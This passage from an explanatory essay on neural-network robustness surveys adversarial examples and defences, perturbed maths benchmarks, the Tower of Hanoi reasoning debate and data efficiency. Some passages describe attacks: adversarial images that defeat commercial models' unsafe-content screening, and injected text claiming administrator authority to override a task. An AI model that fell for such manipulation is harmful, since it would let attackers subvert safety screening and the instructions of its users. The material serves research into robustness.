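The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not what the weights respond to. Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures so that a network would mistake, for instance, a dog for a cat. They then labelled the altered pictures "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures of this kind. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have carried some real information about cats.

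"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) used the term "non-robust features" for patterns that help a network predict the right answer but do not survive small changes to the input. Reliance on these features would explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on different photographs of cats would pick up the same patterns. Non-robust features differ from the shortcuts in shortcut learning, which stop working on data from a different source, because they can keep working on new photographs until somebody tampers with the images.

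Several research groups published replies in the online journal *Distill*. According to the philosopher Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the result. He also describes evidence that people can perceive these patterns to some extent. People shown adversarial images and a choice of labels did much better than chance at guessing which label a computer had assigned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later objected that a truly useful feature should help under more than one training method.

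*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can alter one by changing others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this vulnerability. Superposition and non-robust features may be compatible explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained to resist attack drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. The origin of adversarial examples is still an open question.

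### Stop signs, a turtle and the average case

At first it was unclear whether adversarial examples would work on physical objects, because distance, angle and lighting change every pixel a camera records. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that a road-sign classifier misread a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern chosen to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle from most angles.

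Both demonstrations had limits. The sign classifier only had to classify pictures of signs, while a car must first find the sign in a street scene. The stickers did not fool systems that do both, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also points out that anyone inspecting such an object can see that somebody has altered it.

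More importantly, no worst-case test measures how often a network will fail on inputs that nobody chose to fool it, including data from a new place or a new camera. Ordinary accuracy is the share of typical inputs that a network gets right. Worst-case accuracy counts an input as right only if the network gets every allowed variation of it right, so one error among countless variations counts as a failure. The digit network described earlier had an ordinary accuracy above 98% and a worst-case accuracy of 0%.

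An adversarial example shows what can happen when somebody has a reason to search for a network's mistakes. It is also evidence about what the network has learned. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared networks to a Potemkin village, a convincing front that works on naturally occurring data without any grasp of the true concept. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, that is too harsh, because the network has learned something true about cats, for example, even though it isn't what people mean by a cat.

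### Defences

Most early defences failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and got past seven. Standard attacks follow the slope of the loss, which these defences had made misleading, random or impossible to compute. That stalled the attacks, but other search methods could still find the bad inputs. Croce and Hein later ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended models. The published worst-case scores had often been more than 10 percentage points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field. A good worst-case score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, unless a mathematical proof shows that no attack of a given size can succeed.

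The defence that lasted is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it to cut their digit network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues put the method in its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

choose the weights that minimise the average of (the highest loss reachable by changing an input by at most ε)

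Each round of training now includes its own search. With the usual ten-step search, a round takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI noted a deeper drawback: the developer has to know in advance what kinds of change an attacker might make. They quoted Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break the 2018 defences, as saying of the field, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

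### What larger models and more data changed

Larger networks make fewer errors on many kinds of damaged picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights, from nearly 50% for small networks to under 15% for the largest. But these tests mostly used random noise, masks and corrupted or redrawn images, and did not search for the worst case, so the results are better evidence about ordinary damage than about attacks.

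For true worst-case inputs, scale has helped mainly in combination with adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and fitted formulas to the results. Their best network correctly classified 94% of unaltered pictures and 74% of attacked ones, up from a previous record of 71%. The formulas predicted that accuracy on attacked pictures would level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

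The ceiling was partly a fault of the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their network had misclassified and often could not name the object either. They judged that in 727 cases the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. If people would have classified all the remaining pictures correctly, their overall score would be about 90%. Excluding those 727 pictures raised the estimate for people to 96% and the network's score to 79%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

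On ImageNet, with changes half as large, an adversarially trained network with a billion weights reached 71% in 2024, more than 10 points above earlier work. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that quoted Carlini, cites this result but concludes that larger pretraining runs without adversarial training had improved robustness little or not at all. This counts against the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, because the training goal mattered more than the amount of training.

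### Does reasoning help?

Zaremba and colleagues tested a different kind of scaling, inference-time compute, by letting OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer before answering. In many text-based tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. Attacks on images remained more successful, fooling o1 46% of the time, and 39% at the longest reasoning shown. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the setting and reverses if attackers can read the reasoning.

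McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed the explanation that reasoning cannot help a model that has already misperceived the picture. They gave three related models 200 images and their attacked versions, with 30 possible answers for each image.

| Model | Adversarial training | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Attacked images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
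| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Only the gains of the two adversarially trained models were statistically clear. Greater size did not make up for a lack of that training. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model that had to choose among 1,000 answers, fell from 57% on ordinary images to 13% on attacked ones, and reasoning raised that only to 18%. In another test, a model given an attacked picture of a weevil produced lengthy reasoning that the insect's snout was absent. After light adversarial training, the same model's reasoning noted the snout 28 times.

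Malik and colleagues tested such protection against stronger attacks, made with full access to the model, and measured how much it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. A standard version of LLaVA answered 55% of questions about ordinary pictures correctly and none about attacked ones. A version whose image encoder had undergone large-scale adversarial pretraining and then further adversarial training scored 49% on ordinary pictures and 30% on attacked ones.

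### Commercial models in 2026

Image-reading models from the leading companies remain vulnerable, even to attackers who cannot see their weights. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested ten of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On average, 77.1% of the altered images led a model to describe a different picture that the researchers had chosen. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

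Despite these numbers, models may have become more robust since 2014. Nie and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by up to 16 brightness steps, whereas GoogLeNet had failed after a change of about one step. When they halved the limit to 8 steps, the attack's average success rate on six of the models dropped from 81.4% to 47.7%. But the older attack had the advantage of full access to the network, so comparing the two results does not cleanly measure progress.

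More reasoning was again not a reliable defence. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70% with high reasoning effort. People can also still use text to get chat models to break their developers' rules. The harm is clearest in jobs where somebody wants the model to fail, such as screening images for unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe images before Nie and colleagues altered them, and 9.1% afterwards.

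## New and altered test questions

To measure how often a model fails on questions that weren't designed to fool it, researchers write new questions of the same kind as those in existing tests, or change existing questions in ways that should make no difference to a person.

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question written after it was trained. Tests with new or altered questions became more useful once companies began training language models on much of the web, because a model's pretraining data may include a published test and its answers. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) cites an online index of such cases that already had 375 entries.

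### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues made a second ImageNet test for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took photographs from Flickr uploaded around the same time as the originals and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers with the original instructions. They then drew a test set of 10,000 from the pictures that passed.

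Every model tested was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, the 2012 Toronto network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Chance cannot explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same public photographs, and had ended up with networks that suited those pictures in particular. In that case the newest networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models barely changed. A straight line described the relation well:

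new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one, which means the years of tuning had produced real progress.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. A small difference in how people filtered photographs had therefore lowered scores by an amount they estimated at about five years of progress.

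The drop is weaker evidence of brittleness than it first appears, because pictures that are harder for a network may also be harder for people. The drop was also not unique to deep learning, since Fisher vectors, an older method that does not use a deep network, lost 11 points as well.

### Effective robustness

A network can do better on the new photographs because it recognises photographs better in general or because it copes unusually well with the change of source. Effective robustness measures the second kind of improvement. It is the network's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary score.

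ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the original test. The line predicts a score of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2, or 66.7%, on the new one. ResNet-152 scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness was 0.3 points. If another network with the same score on the original test had reached 74% on the new one, its effective robustness would have been 7.3 points.

None of the best-known networks came close to that. The 2012 network was about 1.5 points above the line, and the others in the main comparison were within a point of it. Better designs had raised both scores without making networks less sensitive to the change.

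A network trained on a much larger and more varied collection of pictures could score above the line for either of two reasons, both of which Marcus's concession about unlimited data left open. It might have learned features that work across sources, or its training data might already include pictures like those in the new test. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by removing the similar pictures from the training data, training again and checking whether the advantage remains.

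### Shortcuts

Data from a new source can also expose shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine whose images look slightly different. A network trained there to detect pneumonia could score well by recognising the machine. New X-rays from the same hospital would not reveal this, because the sickest patients would still be X-rayed with the portable machine. At a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, the network would do much worse.

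Text also contains shortcuts that a network can use to determine whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary examples, a sentence that follows often repeats words from the first, so a network could do well by comparing vocabulary. It would then wrongly label "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge." To catch this error, a researcher has to write pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

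Rogers and Luccioni described shortcut learning as a well-studied cause of brittleness in language models of BERT's generation, around 2018. They argued that it persisted in the much larger models of 2023, which still failed on altered versions of tasks they could otherwise do. But they granted that unfamiliar inputs no longer broke the system completely, as they had with early symbolic programs, which failed abruptly on anything beyond what their makers had written down.

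### New names and numbers

The best-known altered test for language models starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18 a day.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers to create GSM-Symbolic, a test of 5,000 new questions. The 25 models they tested were consistently less accurate on the new questions than on the 100 originals, and they took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

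Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined this result in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found it much less solid. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 80 right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a drop of a few points may be noise. The 5,000 new questions do not solve the problem, because the 50 versions of each problem share much of its difficulty and do not count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. They retested 20 of the models, all with openly available weights, using a statistical method that allows for this, and found a significant change in only eight.

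They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although the GSM-Symbolic paper had claimed otherwise. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits in each question. Janet's problem has a 16 and a 2 in digits, so its total is 1.2 + 0.3, or 1.5. If the ducks laid 160 eggs, the total would be 2.5. The size of the numbers accounted for half of the significant results that remained.

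Długosz and colleagues also varied the prompt, rewriting the worked examples in four ways. Two of these asked for a short Python program so that the computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant loss with any of the four versions. The other three seemed to struggle for different reasons, including arithmetic and keeping track of which number belonged to what.

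A test of this size could easily miss a small loss, so a result that misses statistical significance does not prove that the models were unaffected. The decline across so many models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions had easier numbers, every model would look worse on the new versions. The evidence was too weak to support a general claim about how language models reason.

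### Irrelevant clauses

A second part of GSM-Symbolic, called GSM-NoOp, is harder to dismiss. It adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Suppose Janet's problem mentions that five of the eggs are a little smaller than the rest. She still makes 18 dollars, but a model that subtracts those five eggs will answer 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this part of the test.

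In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked inside a model to see where the mistake arises. The original questions were never released, so the researchers made their own. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and they picked the one most likely to distract without changing the answer. They also wrote control clauses that used the same numbers in a harmless description. They gave all of these questions to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers. In 720 of its wrong answers, the model's written reasoning included a number that appeared only in the irrelevant clause.

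By their account, the model handles a word problem in four stages:

1. It drops the details of the story. Before layer 22, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state just ahead of the answer could detect particular names and objects from the problem 78% of the time. From layer 22 on, it did no better than chance.
2. By layer 36, it has settled which operations to perform.
3. At layer 40, the numbers from the problem enter the calculation.
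4. The remaining layers work out the result.

To locate the error, Qu and Gomes took questions that the model got wrong with the distracting clause but right with the harmless one. They replaced the model's internal representation of the first version with that of the second, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, the swap fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The distracting clause caused the error between these layers, while the model was selecting its operations.

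The researchers traced the damage to a set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads pushed the model towards using the irrelevant clause and others pushed against it. When they doubled the output of 134 heads that pushed against it, the model correctly answered 51% of the questions it had previously got wrong. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19%, so almost any disturbance might fix some of the mistakes.

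These results make it hard to describe the model as just matching questions to ones it has seen. It sets aside story details, such as the ducks and the muffins, and plans a solution, roughly as a person does. But it is still brittle in the sense the critics meant, because a sentence that a careful reader would ignore can make that plan wrong.

### Which models still get distracted

More capable models resist such clauses better, though how much better depends on the test. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways and at several strengths, producing 4,473 test questions. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight model phi4-mini. A model "collapsed" at a given strength if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered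 problems.

The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, spelling mistakes and odd formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant and padded text, where GPT-4o-mini collapsed.

*BanglaMATH* (2025), however, reports that the same Gemini model and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of their accuracy on Bengali school maths problems after two irrelevant facts were added. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because a loss of just under 20% would not have counted as a collapse by Golsefid's rule. Language models are also trained on far less Bengali than English, so the problems may have been less familiar.

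*DAGGER* (2026) compared types of model on Bengali problems. When distractors were added, one small standard model's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length used more inference-time compute, writing about five times as much text. They did better overall but still lost 14 to 20 points.

All four models failed on two of Golsefid's alterations. One added instructions that conflicted with the problem, ranging from a mild hint at the wrong operation to a sentence that claimed an administrator's authority to override the task. It is debatable whether this measures reasoning, because a chat model is supposed to follow its user's instructions, and the test counts it as wrong if it follows the added ones.

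The other alteration gave the problem an impossible premise, such as a hen laying minus four eggs a day. The models mostly calculated an answer instead of pointing out that the question made no sense. They were, however, good at noticing when a question lacked essential information or cited made-up evidence.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

School maths problems became too easy to separate the best models, so critics moved to problems they could make harder step by step. The most contested example came from Apple, where several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers tested the new "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

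In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that people did better on the 2025 exam of a mathematics competition for American school students than on the 2024 exam, but models did worse. One possible reason was that the 2024 exam was in the models' training data. To avoid this problem, they used four puzzles that they could make larger at will and whose solutions a program could check move by move.

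The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is also there.

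Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and produced less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves.

Two further results made the paper controversial. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their length limit. When the researchers put the complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

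### The replies

Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three, yet the test had marked the models wrong for failing to do it.

This was a serious mistake, but it explains only part of the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, so the length of the solution was not the main difficulty. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three,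 where very few sequences of moves work.

As a second objection, Lawsen suggested that the models had cut their answers short before reaching the token limit. In a Tower of Hanoi solution posted on Twitter, one model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, but the models failed at eight or nine.

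Later experiments suggest that this is not the full explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks up, often moving back and forth between the same positions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models never cut their answers short on puzzles of up to eight disks, the size at which Shojaee and colleagues had seen almost complete collapse.

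Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The program is a standard exercise that the models may have remembered, but writing it shows that they could express the method. Shojaee and colleagues had already given the models the method, so the failures must have come from carrying it out.

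### Why a small error rate looks like a collapse

Small errors add up over a long solution, as they did when a language model joined the last letters of twelve words. If each move is right with probability *p*, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct solution is *p* raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right |
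|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

A model in the third column of the table would go from solving most five-disk puzzles to solving almost no eight-disk ones without getting worse at choosing moves. A sharp drop is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the general method. Small improvements in accuracy also matter, since cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model handle about three more disks before it fails.

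But this does not fully account for Apple's results, because the error rate per move rose as the puzzle grew. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 50. The same error rate would spoil about a third of five-disk solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. The model also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, although the same method solves both.

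*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same pattern in a test that gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to execute the plan. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps rose. Larger models carried out many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step, and reasoning before answering let models carry out more steps still. These results are evidence for scaling, although a conventional program would be as accurate on its thousandth step as on its first.

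### Puzzles in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the method to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They divided each puzzle into difficulty levels and again used a program to check every solution.

The strongest models stayed reliable at harder levels. In River Crossing, the puzzle with the worst scores in Apple's tests, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable throughout, while the others often failed from the second level on. But every model eventually failed on some puzzles. None solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth.

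No model was best at every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved every problem up to the sixth level when asked to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, but it failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. A person who had learned to plan ahead carefully would probably do so in all of these puzzles, so the uneven results suggest that the models rely partly on skills specific to each puzzle.

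Utsho and colleagues go further and treat the abruptness of the failures as a sign of "heuristic pattern matching". But the formula behind the table above, which comes from their paper, predicts abrupt failure from a small constant error rate. They also counted an answer as a failure if the checking program could not read it, and gave the models no extra room for harder levels, so Lawsen's complaint about confusing reasoning with output partly applies here too.

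### Whether the gap closed

Changing the names and numbers in test questions may never have lowered models' scores much. Adding irrelevant clauses now lowers scores less than it once did, at least in English, and the better models of 2025 usually ignored material that misled weaker ones. The strongest models now solve larger puzzles than earlier models could, but they fail when the puzzles get larger still. These results probably understate the abilities of the best models at the end of 2026, since even GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the latest.

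Some of the remaining failures are better evidence for the critics than others. Few people could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, so a model that fails there is not brittle in the critics' sense. Questions with impossible premises are much better evidence of brittleness. Most people would object to a hen that lays minus four eggs, but all four models Golsefid tested tended to do the arithmetic.

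## How much data networks need, compared with people

The models that did the arithmetic when asked about a hen laying minus four eggs were trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Critics in the 2010s called networks data-hungry by comparing them with people, and some of those comparisons have held up better than others.

### Words, syllables, letters and games

Marcus used his invented word "schmister", for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to show how much people can learn from one sentence. They can infer, for instance, that their parents probably no longer have a schmister, though the definition doesn't mention parents. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition. The image networks of the time could not take a definition as input.

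He also cited his 1999 experiment in which seven-month-olds seemed to learn a pattern of syllables in two minutes. In the original, 15 of 16 infants listened longer when new syllables broke the pattern. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, played the same recordings to 96 infants in four laboratories and found no difference in listening time. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then used new recordings in 30 laboratories. They analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months and found strong statistical evidence against an effect.

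Looking time is an indirect measure, and an earlier analysis that pooled 91 studies found a small effect, so infants may still learn such rules in ways this method misses. But the two-minute experiment is no longer good evidence that people need very little data. Its failure also weakens Marcus's argument, based on infants, that the ability to use abstract rules appears early in life.

Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, provides a firmer comparison. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released it in 2015 to test learning from a single example, whereas ImageNet had about 1,200 per category. In their main task, a person sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet in someone else's handwriting. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong at most 4.5% of the time, and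 a simple convolutional network was wrong 13.5% of the time.

The network had first trained on 964 other characters from 30 alphabets. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) showed how much such background training matters. They compared prototypical networks, which are trained on many small one-example recognition problems, with their own program, Bayesian Program Learning, which represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes.

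| Background training | Prototypical network's errors | Bayesian Program Learning's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alphabets | 30.1% | 4.0–4.3% |
| 30 alphabets | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| 30 alphabets plus rotated copies | 6.0% | not reported |

Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so the top row is closest to human experience. The comparison between the two programs is uneven because the researchers built the idea of strokes into their program and trained it on recordings of people drawing. Another network reached an error rate of 1.5%, below the human figure, using rotated and distorted copies. So by 2019 a network could learn a character from one example as well as a person, but only after much more practice with other characters. It also could not do the rest of the Omniglot challenge, including drawing new examples and inventing new characters.

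DeepMind's DQN learned 49 Atari games by reinforcement learning, from only the screen pixels and the score, and played 29 of them at or above human level. But it trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for about two hours. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which Lake wrote with three colleagues, examines Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of what the professional did. An improved version reached 83% of the professional's score, but only 46% after 231 hours and under 3.5% after two, while random play earns about 1.5%. In an informal test, two of the four colleagues matched the professional after watching two minutes of video and playing for 15 to 20 minutes.

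Later programs needed much less practice. EfficientZero (2021) learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses the predictions to plan its moves. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, about 1/500 of DQN's practice, its median score was above the human reference level. The highest scores still took far longer. *GDI* (2021) notes that Agent57, a leading Atari program, needed decades of play for results comparable to world records that people set within a few years or even months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, includes a target closer to what Lake and his colleagues had in mind, which is to beat human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play and with no game-specific knowledge.

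A reviewer of the 2016 paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, goals and other games, while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and his co-authors agreed, but said the difference supported their argument that people learn quickly because they never start from scratch, and that machines shouldn't start from scratch either. If they were right, a network with enough prior experience should also need few examples of a new task.

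### Fewer examples per task, more data in total

In this debate, "data" could mean either the labelled examples a network needs for each new task or all the data used to train it. For the 2012 ImageNet network, both were the same 1.2 million photographs, so there was little reason to distinguish them. Pretraining reduced the number of labelled examples needed for each new task but greatly increased the total amount of training data.

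On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, scored 69 out of 100 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 labelled examples. GPT-3 beat that score with fewer than eight examples of each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, or fewer than 64 in all, about 1/2,000 of the number BERT used. But BERT was pretrained on a little over 3 billion words, by the count in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), and GPT-3 on more than 50 times as many.

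### How a model learns from its prompt

One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-3 was to remove stray symbols from a word. A few-shot prompt for this task could look like this:

```
p.l!a/n e.t = planet
w/i.n!d o.w = window
g!a.r/d e!n =
```

The model processes it as follows:

1. The computer splits the prompt into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers.
2. In each layer of the transformer, the last equals sign can draw on the two earlier ones, the words that followed them and the letters on its own line.
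3. The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the model has picked up the pattern, "garden" or its first piece gets a high probability.
4. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the line ends.

Because the weights don't change, the model retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. OpenAI's researchers did not train GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples in a prompt. They attributed the ability to pretraining, because ordinary text often contains several instances of the same task in a row, such as a list of words with their translations. A model that recognises the pattern will predict the next line better.

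GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words when given only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited the number of examples in a prompt. About 60% of its training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers used the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the crawl. They also trained seven smaller versions and found that the larger models generally gained more from examples in the prompt.

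On some tasks, GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for them. It supplied the missing last word of a passage 86% of the time, compared with a previous record of 68%. It also answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test from memory, while a fine-tuned system that could look things up answered 68%.

It failed badly on other tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It scored about 47% on reading questions from school English exams, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90%. It could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, even with 100 examples. One likely reason is that it receives text as tokens, which are often whole words or large pieces of them, rather than letter by letter as a person does.

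OpenAI's researchers also tried something close to the schmister test. They told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it wrote about people who "screeghed at each other". These examples were unscored illustrations, and using a word in a sentence takes less reasoning than working out that one's parents have no schmisters. Still, Marcus had written that deep learning had no mechanism for using new words correctly on the basis of verbal definitions, and a deep network had now done so.

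It is less clear how much a model learns from a prompt. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that GPT-3 might sometimes be recognising a task it had learned in pretraining. They thought it probably learned tasks involving made-up words and scrambled letters from the prompt, but must have learned to translate French in pretraining. When a skill comes from pretraining, the examples in the prompt help the model select it, and the number of examples is a poor measure of how much data it took to learn the skill.

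### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. By the age of 12 that adds up to between 24 million and 84 million, which the challenge's organisers round up to 100 million. At OpenAI's average of 0.7 words per token, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to 210 billion words:

210 billion ÷ 100 million = 2,100

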